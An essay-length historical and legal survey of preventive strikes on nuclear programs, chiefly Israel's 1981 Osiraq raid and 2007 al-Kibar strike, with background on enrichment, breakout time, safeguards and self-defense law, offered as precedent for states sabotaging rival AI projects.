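# Preventive strikes on nuclear weapons programs as precedents for unilateral action against AI projects

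## Preventive force, routes to a bomb and the law on self-defense

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria in 2007. The Stuxnet computer worm broke centrifuges in Iran, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In each case, a government judged for itself that a rival's program had become too dangerous to leave alone. Writers on artificial intelligence cite these attacks because they expect AI to pose a similar choice. A state that believed a rival was close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might sabotage the project rather than live with the result. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would build a system of deterrence on the threat of such sabotage. Nuclear comparisons are common in this literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance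 Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons on governing AI. Critics of the comparison reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy and is harder to detect.

### Preventive and pre-emptive force

A pre-emptive strike aims to stop an attack that the striking state believes is about to happen, as when a state bombs an enemy's missile launchers hours before it expects them to be used. A preventive strike aims at a danger that may arise later. For example, a state might bomb a neighbor's half-built reactor because the reactor might yield bomb material in five years and the neighbor might then use a bomb made from it.

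Pre-emptive strikes are easier to judge in hindsight than preventive ones. The Stanley Center, a US policy organization, points out that a state that pre-empts takes on a burden of proof, since later events may show that no attack was coming. A preventive strike leaves much less to check, because nobody can observe what the owner of a destroyed reactor would have done with it. In *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, Wilmshurst (2005) considers this a fatal flaw in any doctrine of prevention, because it rules out judging lawfulness after the event.

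Lawyers use these terms differently. Wilmshurst prefers "anticipatory" for force against an imminent attack. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, also reserves "anticipatory" for cases such as missiles about to be launched. It applies "pre-emptive" to a more distant danger, in which the potential victim expects a tangible course of action to grow into an attack shortly.

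### Two routes to a bomb

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, the plutonium or uranium whose chain reaction drives the explosion. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes two ways to produce it: making plutonium-239 in a reactor, or enriching uranium until it contains enough of the isotope U-235.

The plutonium route starts with U-238, the isotope that makes up most of natural uranium. In a running reactor, some of the U-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over hours and days. Operators must then remove the spent fuel and separate the plutonium from highly radioactive fission products in a reprocessing plant. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist Holdren judges reprocessing more demanding and dangerous than enrichment, and harder to conceal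 and protect.

A reactor is also a large building in one place, so an attacker that finds it may be able to destroy it in a single raid. A reactor without fuel contains no fission products, and fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, so a strike before startup would release little radioactivity. After the reactor has run for a while, the same strike could spread radioactivity over the surrounding country. Fueling and startup are therefore a natural point of no return for the attacker, the stage after which it believes a strike would no longer work or would have unacceptable consequences. Foreign governments can often estimate when a reactor will reach that stage from the progress of construction.

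Enrichment raises the share of U-235 in uranium, which is naturally 99.3% U-238 and 0.7% U-235. Most power reactors run on fuel with about 5% U-235. Uranium with 20% or more is called highly enriched. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, gives 20% as the lowest concentration practicable for a weapon, though weapon designers usually want more than 90%. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers separate them by their slight difference in mass. They feed uranium hexafluoride gas into centrifuges, whose rotors spin at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in U-235. One centrifuge achieves very little, so operators link many into a cascade, in which the enriched gas passes forward to the next centrifuge and the depleted gas goes back to the previous one.

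A centrifuge hall has no reactor core to burst, and it can be small. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), the enrichment specialist R. Scott Kemp estimates that a centrifuge plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps as little as $20 million in 2014. He compares centrifuges with the wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which covered 44 acres under one roof and employed some 12,000 people at its peak. A government can put plants as small as the one Kemp describes in tunnels, or spread its machines over several sites and keep some of them secret. An attacker has to find them before bombing them, and in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp calls detecting a clandestine centrifuge program "enormously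 difficult".

### How much work each enrichment level represents

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The amount of work depends only on the quantities of uranium and their concentrations of U-235, whatever machine does the job. If F kilograms of feed go in, and P kilograms of product and T kilograms of depleted "tails" come out, the work is

W = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

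and p, t and f are the fractions of U-235 in the product, tails and feed.

Suppose an operator wants 1 kg of uranium at 90%, starts from uranium at 60%, and accepts tails at 20%. Because U-235 is conserved, the feed must be (0.90 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 1.75 kg, which leaves 0.75 kg of tails. The values of V are 1.758 at 90%, 0.832 at 20% and 0.081 at 60%. The work is then 1.758 + (0.75 × 0.832) − (1.75 × 0.081), or about 2.2 SWU. Holdren puts the work of bringing natural uranium to 60% at 125 SWU per kilogram, so the 1.75 kg of feed had already taken about 219 SWU, and the step from 60% to 90% accounts for only 1% of the total work.

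Counting atoms helps explain why most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 60%. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of U-235 and 993 of U-238. To reach 60%, the operator has to remove all but about five of the U-238 atoms. Reaching 90% requires removing about four more.

Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, calculated that Iran had put about 55,330 SWU into the 440.9 kg of 60% uranium it held on the eve of the June 2025 attacks, and needed only 564 more to bring it to 90%. The exact share of the work already done depends on how much U-235 is left in the tails. Holdren assumes tails of 0.3%, which waste far less U-235 but take more work, and finds that 60% uranium has had 97% of the work needed to reach the 93% that weapon designers are said to prefer.

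Enrichment level is therefore a poor threshold of danger, the point at which a government judges that it must stop a rival's program by force. By the time uranium reaches 90%, the enrichment work is finished. At 20%, about nine-tenths of the work is already done, by the same formula with 0.3% tails. Even 5% uranium, ordinary power-reactor fuel, is 71% of the way to weapons grade on Holdren's figures, and no government could treat every stock of it as a reason for war. A state also does not strictly need 90% uranium to build a bomb. Holdren cites unclassified calculations in which a simple implosion bomb with 60% uranium yields 2.5 to 4 kilotons, compared with 10 to 15 for the same mass of 93% uranium.

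The amount of uranium a state has and the centrifuges it can use matter at least as much as the enrichment level. Breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, combines all three. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it can no longer exclude a bomb. Goldston calculates that one cascade of 175 Iranian IR-6 centrifuges, with a capacity of 912 SWU a year, could produce that much at 90% enrichment in 25 days if it started from 60% uranium. The same cascade would need nearly six years if it started from natural uranium. A stock at 60% therefore makes concealment easier, because the secret plant that finishes the enrichment can be smaller, a risk that Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* points to.

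Breakout time excludes the time needed to build the weapon. The IAEA allows one to three weeks to turn the enriched gas into metal components, and Holdren reports estimates of a month to a year to fabricate a weapon once the material is in hand. A government that plans around breakout time is therefore using a point that is fairly measurable but comes before a usable bomb would exist.

### What the treaty allows and what inspectors can see

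The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, recognizes five nuclear-armed states. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In exchange, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty sets no limit on enrichment. A state may build centrifuges, declare them, and accumulate highly enriched uranium under inspection until it is weeks from having enough for a bomb. It may also withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

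At a declared site, inspectors can establish how much material is present, how enriched it is and whether any is missing. The precise figure for Iran's stock, 440.9 kg, shows how well this can work. Detecting misuse quickly is harder. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, at Princeton University, calculated that the operators of a large commercial plant could make 17 significant quantities in a month by reconfiguring one-eighth of it. They propose installing unattended measuring equipment inside the plant that would prompt inspectors to follow up quickly.

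Accounting for known nuclear material cannot rule out a secret plant, and it reveals little about what a government intends. Still, US and IAEA officials said before and after the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took effect that they could detect an Iranian breakout even at clandestine facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). This is hard to reconcile with Kemp's view, though inspectors then had unusually wide access in Iran. The agreement also allowed more time to react. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2025) estimates that its limits would have kept Iran's breakout time at declared facilities to a year or more for at least ten years.

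In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring under the agreement. The 2026 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* records that the IAEA has since worked there only under Iran's basic safeguards agreement. Inspectors could no longer track centrifuge manufacturing, and Goldston therefore thinks it credible that Iran has one or more cascades at an unknown location. He has no evidence that such a cascade exists, and a government weighing a strike would have to act on the same kind of inference.

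### The UN Charter and the *Caroline* formula

Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, members must refrain from any "threat or use of force against the territorial integrity or political independence" of another state. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" for a member "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that exercises it must report to the Council immediately.

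The other lawful ground for force is a decision by the Council. Articles 39 and 42 allow it to act against any "threat to the peace", a broader category than armed attack, so it can authorize force against a danger that is still distant. Such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

Whether Article 51 permits any force before an attack has begun is disputed. Those who think it does usually rely on a formula older than the Charter. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Upper Canada, American sympathizers were using the steamboat *Caroline* to supply rebels on an island in the Niagara River. A British force crossed to the American side at night, set the boat on fire and sent it toward the falls. Britain pleaded self-defense. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, answered in 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity "instant,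 overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation". It would also have to show that its forces had done nothing "unreasonable or excessive", since an act justified by necessity must stay within it. Lord Ashburton, negotiating for Britain, accepted the principle in 1842 but argued that the facts met it. Jennings (1938) wrote in *The Caroline and McLeod Cases* that the affair changed self-defense "from a political excuse to a legal doctrine".

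Lawyers draw two main conditions from Webster's words, necessity and imminence. Necessity means that no peaceful alternative is likely to work. Imminence, as Wilmshurst explains it, means that any further delay would leave the threatened state unable to defend itself effectively against the attack. She judges this by the gravity of the threatened attack, the attacker's capability and the chance of surprise, as well as by how soon the attack may come.

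Wilmshurst's test concerns the last chance to stop an intended attack, and she excludes force that would only keep a threat from emerging. A government therefore does not meet the test merely because it believes it is about to lose its last chance to act before a reactor is completed. On her account, even possession of weapons of mass destruction, without an intent to attack, gives other states no right to strike. She adds that states judging whether an attack is imminent will still consider how difficult it is to determine intent and how catastrophic a mistake could be.

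## Israel's bombing of the Osiraq reactor in 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a research reactor that French and Italian engineers were building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, just outside Baghdad. The French called it Osirak, often spelled Osiraq, and the Iraqis called it Tammuz. Other governments condemned the raid, but Western officials later cited it as proof that a preventive strike can work. Since 2003, memoirs by Iraqi scientists and other new Iraqi sources have given historians reasons to doubt that this one did.

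### What the reactor could have produced

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970, and the treaty entitled it to a reactor under IAEA safeguards. It first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), writes that this reactor could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused but agreed in 1975 to supply a 70-megawatt materials-testing reactor and a smaller research reactor. The main reactor's core sat in a pool of ordinary water, and a reactor of this kind has few spare neutrons to turn U-238 into plutonium.

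Iraq could have tried to build a bomb from the reactor's fuel, which was uranium enriched to 93%. France delivered about 12 kg of it in 1980, roughly half of the IAEA's significant quantity. By then France had developed Caramel, a fuel enriched to only 7% and useless for a bomb, and tried to supply that instead. Iraq refused, and France gave way, largely because Caramel was not yet commercially available.

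Iraq could also have used the running reactor to make plutonium. Its fuel, enriched to 93%, contained very little U-238, the isotope that turns into plutonium, so the operators would have had to add some. According to Reiter, they could have put 15 to 20 uranium elements into the core and surrounded it with a "blanket" of more uranium. The CIA expected this to yield about 1 kg of plutonium a year, Iraqi scientists about 2 kg, the French about 4 kg and the Israelis about 8 kg. Reiter writes that even the most sophisticated bomb design needs 5 kg. The reactor would therefore have taken five years to make enough for one bomb by the CIA's estimate and less than eight months by Israel's. Different assumptions about the blanket probably explain much of the gap, since the CIA's estimate rose to 10 kg a year with a blanket.

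The CIA also thought Iraq would struggle to build a blanket without the IAEA or the French noticing. French technicians worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports, under an agreement that ran until 1989. IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks, and the agency would probably have installed cameras over the pool. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move radioactive rods weighing up to 20 kg in or out of the pool some 1,200 times. It would also have used more fuel than research required, and France could have cut off the supply. According to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), declassified US documents strongly suggest that the Europeans building the reactor had already secretly contained Iraq's ambitions.

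Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, testified to US senators on 19 June 1981 that these safeguards did not cover Iraq's most sensitive facilities. The agency's comments on his testimony appear in the hearing record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). The agency's director-general objected that Richter had never inspected Osiraq. Other critics warned that Iraq could shut inspectors out on a pretext or black out the cameras as a wartime precaution. Iraq had barred inspectors for a few months in late 1980, saying that the plant was unsafe after an Iranian air raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout with access to the fuel, and that the IAEA later accounted for all of it.

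Reiter makes a good case that Iraq could not have made plutonium at Osiraq unnoticed. The part of his argument that relies on cameras is weaker, because the IAEA and Iraq had not yet agreed on detailed inspection rules when Israel bombed the reactor. He also has to assume that France would have cut off the fuel, but France had already given way once over what kind of fuel to send.

Iraq's leaders did want a bomb eventually. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the reactor purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". In July 1979 US diplomats told Italy they strongly believed that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability. Osiraq was poorly suited to that aim, but the Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), that Iraq wanted it for the know-how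 its scientists would need if Iraq later acquired an unsafeguarded reactor better suited to making plutonium. If she is right, Israel misjudged the reactor's purpose, though it was correct about Iraq's long-term interest in a bomb.

### Iran's raid and the Israeli decision

Israel tried diplomacy and sabotage first. Moshe Dayan, as foreign minister, asked France, Italy and the United States for assurances that the project would stop, but did not get them. In April 1979 Israeli agents bombed reactor parts awaiting shipment in the French port of La Seyne-sur-Mer. The explosion damaged the core but did not destroy it (Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, 2025). In response, France strengthened the safeguards by adding a clause to its contract that required French staff to supervise the reactor for ten years.

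Iran attacked next, sending two F-4 jets to bomb Tuwaitha on 30 September 1980, eight days after Iraq had invaded. The jets avoided the reactor dome because Iranian planners feared it might already hold fuel. The attack damaged "only secondary buildings", according to a CIA situation report that Fields quotes. Many of the French and Italian technicians left, though some of the French stayed, and others returned in February 1981 to make repairs. According to *When Iran Bombed Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (2012), an Unredacted blog post about the CIA's report of the attack, Iran very likely gave Israel aerial photographs of the site.

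Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government was by then discussing an attack of its own. One reason, according to Time's *Attack - and Fallout*, was an intelligence report that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small nuclear weapons within a year. Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, thought Iraq would need five to ten years to produce the material for a weapon, and wanted to keep looking for a nonmilitary solution. Later histories conflict about the position of Yitzhak Hofi, the director of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. In one, he told Begin in October 1980 that only an air strike would stop the program. In another, he pressed Begin to call the strike off.

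Estimates within the Israeli government of how soon Iraq could have a bomb ranged from one year to ten, and Prime Minister Begin based his decision on a worst-case estimate of one to two years. After the raid he told reporters that Saddam would have had three to five bombs in two to four years.

Begin's ministers disagreed mainly about the political cost. Dayan, Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin and Ezer Weizman, who served as defense minister until 1980, opposed an attack, fearing that it would derail the new peace with Egypt and damage relations with France. Begin and Ariel Sharon expected much less trouble. In October 1980 the cabinet approved the attack by ten votes to six. It seems to have left the date to a smaller group, because most ministers learned of the raid only when Begin summoned them to his home on the afternoon of the raid (Kroeger, 1981, *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's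 Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981*).

The timing of the raid depended largely on when Iraq would fuel the reactor. In October 1980 the Mossad told Begin that it would be running by June 1981. French technicians installing the reactor later said they had expected to start it only at the end of 1981. Begin argued that Israel had to strike before startup or not at all, because bombing a working reactor could spread lethal radioactivity as far as Baghdad. Warren Donnelly, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, examined this claim after the raid and judged lethal doses in Baghdad most unlikely, though people at the reactor might have received some radiation. Israel could therefore still have attacked after the reactor was fueled, though with more risk to people nearby and probably worse political consequences for itself.

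Two elections also affected the timing. In May 1981 France elected François Mitterrand, whom Reiter describes as friendlier to Israel than earlier French leaders and keener to control nuclear exports. That gave Israel a reason to wait, but on 26 May Mitterrand's foreign minister said that France would honor its existing agreements. Israel was due to vote on 30 June, and if Begin lost, the decision would pass to the opposition leader, Shimon Peres. Peres later criticized the raid as an election ploy. Begin denied this, and his Likud party finished one seat ahead. The cabinet had approved the attack eight months before the election, which counts against Peres's charge but does not rule out that the election influenced the date.

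### The raid and the Begin Doctrine

Eight F-16s, each carrying two 2,000-pound bombs, flew to Iraq through Jordanian and Saudi airspace with six F-15s as escorts. At least eight of the sixteen bombs hit the reactor dome, and the attack lasted less than two minutes. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, Damien Chaussepied. Israel had chosen a Sunday because it believed the foreign staff would be away, and most of the 150 or so French and Italian technicians did have the day off, according to Kroeger. No Israelis died in the raid, though three pilots had died in accidents while training for it.

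The bombs destroyed the reactor's containment vessel and the control room next to it, according to the CIA assessment *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983). Other equipment survived, including heat exchangers and pumps that Iraq later planned to reuse. The 12 kg of highly enriched fuel, the only material at the site that Iraq could have put directly into a bomb, also survived.

Country Studies, a series of handbooks on individual nations, records that the Israeli government's statement after the raid cited "sources of unquestioned reliability" to claim that Iraq was producing nuclear bombs at Osiraq. That claim went well beyond the evidence, because the reactor had never run. The statement also set out a general policy that Israel would on no account let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. Two days after the attack, Begin told reporters that he had acted "now, not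 later, because later may be too late". He called the raid "anticipatory self-defense at its best", using a term that lawyers such as Wilmshurst reserve for force against an imminent attack. In a television interview about a week after the raid, he said that every future Israeli prime minister would do the same in similar circumstances.

This policy became known as the Begin Doctrine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) summarizes it as a refusal to let states that seek Israel's elimination develop weapons of mass destruction. The doctrine treats developing the weapons as a threat, even when there is no sign that an enemy is about to use them. Begin did not specify how far development had to go, but he ordered the strike on Osiraq while the reactor was unfinished and under international inspection.

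### How other governments responded

On 19 June all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. It "strongly condemns" the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, calls on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in the future, and describes the attack as a serious threat to the entire IAEA safeguards regime. It notes that Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, that the IAEA had testified that these were applied satisfactorily, and that Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It urges Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards and states that Iraq is entitled to "appropriate redress", but it imposes no sanctions. Governments and lawyers still argue about whether self-defense could ever cover such an attack.

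The absence of sanctions was a deliberate American choice. The raid surprised the Reagan administration, although its predecessor had received clear signs that Israel might attack. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger pressed for a tough response. He told the British ambassador that Begin must have "taken leave of his senses", according to British files in HuffPost UK's *Americans 'Stunned' By Israel's 1981 Attack On Iraqi Nuclear Reactor*. In *Israel's Air Strike on Iraq's Nuclear Facility*, written two days after the raid, White House aide Tanter (1981) recommended a "middle course" that would distance Washington from the strike without punishing Israel severely. Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed a similar approach at the United Nations, where the United States would condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment". President Reagan approved this plan on 12 June.

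The Reagan administration suspended the delivery of four F-16s to Israel. Israel had used American aircraft in the raid, and US law allowed it to use them against its neighbors only in "legitimate self-defense". In the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, the historians Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz use declassified files to show that a week after the raid, the national security advisor, Richard Allen, told Reagan he did not have to determine whether Israel had broken US law and advised him to treat the matter as political. The administration lifted the suspension after two months.

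The IAEA reacted more strongly because its own credibility was at stake. Its Board of Governors condemned the raid within a week. In September 1981 its General Conference did the same and suspended technical assistance to Israel, but a proposal to expel Israel failed. A year later the conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States resumed full participation only in February 1983, after Israel's status had been clarified. The consequences for Israel were therefore small and mostly temporary, as Begin and Sharon had expected.

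### Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb

Iraq had no nuclear weapon when a US-led coalition went to war with it in January 1991, and many officials credited Israel. Dick Cheney, then the US defense secretary, personally thanked the Osiraq pilots for making "our job easier". The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak later estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years. One of the pilots, Amos Yadlin, wrote in June 2025 that the raid had "eliminated Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions", in an article quoted by the Libertarian Institute's *Lessons Unlearned from Israel’s Bombing of Iraq’s Osirak Reactor* (2025).

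Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's 2004 article the best-argued version of this view. Tamsett reasons that losing the reactor forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for uranium enrichment, which then ran into supply, scientific and engineering problems that Iraq could not solve in time. The first step of this argument is well supported. The CIA's 2004 Duelfer Report, in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2005), found that the loss of Osiraq and the failure to replace it pushed Iraq into a more clandestine enrichment program by the mid-1980s. France had agreed in principle to rebuild the reactor, and Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay, but the talks collapsed in 1984.

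Reiter disputes how much Iraq lost. Tamsett assumed Osiraq would have made 25 kg of plutonium a year, about three times even the Israeli estimate. If the reactor would have made a few kilograms a year, and if inspectors would have noticed any attempt to do so, the raid closed off a route that was unlikely to lead to a bomb. Reiter adds that Iraq bought a great deal of sensitive equipment abroad after 1981, including centrifuge technology from West Germany.

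The raid seems to have made Saddam more determined. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned since 1979. Jafar eventually ran the weapons program. According to Jafar's memoir, Saddam told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that it could deceive its enemies better from inside. IAEA inspectors could then keep confirming that Osiraq was in ruins while Iraq built in secret elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their facilities, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the structure standing for quick repair.

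Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. Writers often repeat these figures as evidence that the attack backfired, but the sources are weak. Reiter took them from Jafar's memoir and from an interview that another Iraqi nuclear scientist, Khidhir Hamza, gave to CNN in February 2003, weeks before the US invasion of Iraq. Saddam's son-in-law, who had defected, called Hamza a "professional liar". The former weapons inspector David Albright, who had written an article with Hamza, came to believe that Hamza exaggerated his experiences. Hamza also gave a different total, 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years of the raid, in an extract published by the History News Network. The program clearly grew a great deal, but the exact numbers are doubtful.

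Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on several newer Iraqi sources and found that the raid had mixed effects. She partly accepts the argument that it delayed Iraq, because it pushed the country onto a harder and slower technical route. But she found that it also triggered a covert weapons program where none had existed. Fields quotes her description of the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". In her view, Iraq's intensified search for a weapon mattered more than the loss of the reactor, and a decade later Iraq "stood on the threshold" of being able to build a weapon.

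Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer differ over what Iraq was doing before 1981. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon in defiance of the treaty, and that the raid strengthened a commitment he had already made. But Reiter's source for the order is Hamza's memoir. Without it, his evidence fits Braut-Hegghammer's account, in which Saddam wanted a bomb but had not yet organized anyone to make one. Claims that the earlier work was harmless or unsuited to weapons also call for caution, because several of the witnesses who make them were describing their own careers.

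When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000 of them. Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994, with enough material for a first bomb. Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two by 1995, counting the output of a smaller program that separated isotopes with magnets. After the invasion, Iraq also began a crash program to make one bomb. It planned to use the 12 kg of French fuel that had survived the raid and about 14 kg of uranium enriched to 80%, which some 50 centrifuges would bring up to 93%. Some UN inspectors thought this could have produced a device by mid-1991. Reiter thinks it would have taken longer, since the Iraqis had yet to build the centrifuges or produce the uranium gas to feed them.

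Saddam's invasion of Kuwait led to a war that Iraq lost to the coalition in early 1991. After the defeat, UN inspectors had access they would not otherwise have had, and they discovered and dismantled the clandestine program. Fields thinks it very possible that without the invasion Iraq would have had a nuclear weapon capability by the mid-to-late 1990s. Braut-Hegghammer has also argued that Iraq could have succeeded during that decade, according to a seminar report by VCDNP, a nonproliferation research center in Vienna.

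These discoveries weaken the claim that Israel kept Saddam from having a bomb in 1991. Iraqi scientists had still not mastered the conversion of enriched uranium into bomb parts, the device that starts the chain reaction, or the explosive lenses that compress the core. Weapon design problems would also have delayed a plutonium bomb, so Reiter concludes that Iraq would probably not have had a weapon in 1991 even if Israel had left the reactor alone.

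It is harder to say what Iraq would have done later in the 1980s without the raid. Reiter concedes that effective inspections at Osiraq might eventually have driven Saddam to start a secret program anyway, but argues that the raid probably made him start sooner, though nobody can test this directly. Outsiders also knew less about Iraq's work after the raid, because the work moved from a site with resident French technicians to places that inspectors did not know existed. Braut-Hegghammer warns that such attacks can create a false sense of security abroad. She also regards Iraq's circumstances as unusual. *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011) reports that she advises against using the case to predict what a strike on another country would do.

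## Israel's bombing of the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007

In the early hours of 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished reactor near al-Kibar, in the desert of Deir ez-Zor province in eastern Syria. Syria had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969 but had told the IAEA nothing about al-Kibar, whereas Iraq had built Osiraq under international inspection. Israel did not admit until March 2018 that it had bombed a reactor. Inspectors did not settle whether the site had held one until 2026, after a new Syrian government let them dig there.

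### How the two governments found the reactor

The fullest public account of the evidence is *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a session with reporters on 24 April 2008. The officials dated contacts between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians to about 1997. By 2003 US analysts thought the contacts probably concerned nuclear work, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 new information pointed to Deir ez-Zor. Analysts searched satellite images of the region and found a large building near the Euphrates, already complete on the outside. It lacked the massive electricity supply, ventilation and cooling systems that would have marked it as a reactor. Israel was following its own leads, and in late 2004 its military began to learn of foreign experts at the site, according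 to *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007* (Heller, 2018).

In the spring of 2007, photographs settled whether the building at al-Kibar was a reactor. Dozens had been taken with handheld cameras inside and outside the building over a period of time, and US officials would not say who had taken them. Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser, recalls in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (2013) that the Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, brought Israel's evidence to the White House in May. US analysts checked that the windows, doors and holes in the walls in the photographs matched those in satellite images.

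Some of the pictures dated from before Syria had closed up the building. They showed a steel liner for a concrete reactor vessel, and a pattern of vertical tubes for control rods and fuel much like that in North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Syria later added thin walls and a light roof, which hid an outline that also resembled the Yongbyon reactor's. Pipes ran up a canyon from the Euphrates to an underground tank, with a separate line to carry the heated water back to the river.

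The reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons and gas to cool its core. Iraq had first asked France for the same type in the 1970s. Graphite absorbs few neutrons, so such a reactor can run on natural uranium and make plutonium in its ordinary fuel, without the uranium "blanket" that Osiraq would have needed. US officials judged al-Kibar similar in size to Yongbyon, which produces about 25 megawatts of heat. As a rule of thumb, a reactor of this kind makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, so 300 days of operation a year would yield nearly 7 kg, enough for about one bomb. The building had no power lines, and the officials considered the reactor poorly suited to research.

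The case for North Korean involvement relied partly on the reactor's design, a type no other country had built in 35 years. A reporter at the April 2008 briefing objected that the design came from Britain's Calder Hall plant and had long been available, so Syria might have copied it without help. The officials answered with a photograph, taken in Syria, of Chon Chibu, the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant, with the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. They also said that senior staff from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction began in 2001, and that a North Korean cargo had probably reached the site in 2006.

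At the time of the strike, the agencies had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build this particular reactor. Their confidence rose afterwards, when a high-level North Korean delegation met Syrian nuclear officials. The agencies thought North Korea had done the work for cash and was unlikely to have placed the reactor in Syria for its own use.

### Why Bush declined and Israel attacked

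US intelligence agencies told President George W. Bush that they had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that its purpose was to supply a nuclear weapons program. Officials stressed that they did believe the second judgment, and that "low" described how much evidence they had for it. They reasoned that Syria was unlikely to have accepted the expense and political risk for any other purpose. But they knew of no reprocessing plant near al-Kibar, which Syria would have needed to extract the plutonium. They also had not detected the other parts of a weapons program and could not say where Syria would get its uranium.

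Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked the United States to bomb the reactor, and Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to do it. President George W. Bush writes in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons program. Four years earlier, he had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. The Brookings Institution's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) argues that after Iraq, the agencies were unwilling to support another major military operation based mainly on intelligence.

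Americans disagreed about how much weight the low-confidence finding deserved. In 2011 the journalist Bob Woodward portrayed Cheney as having failed to learn from earlier intelligence failures. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), three officials who had taken part in the deliberations, called his account "revisionist and misleading" in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*. Both they and Woodward's anonymous sources had a stake in the argument.

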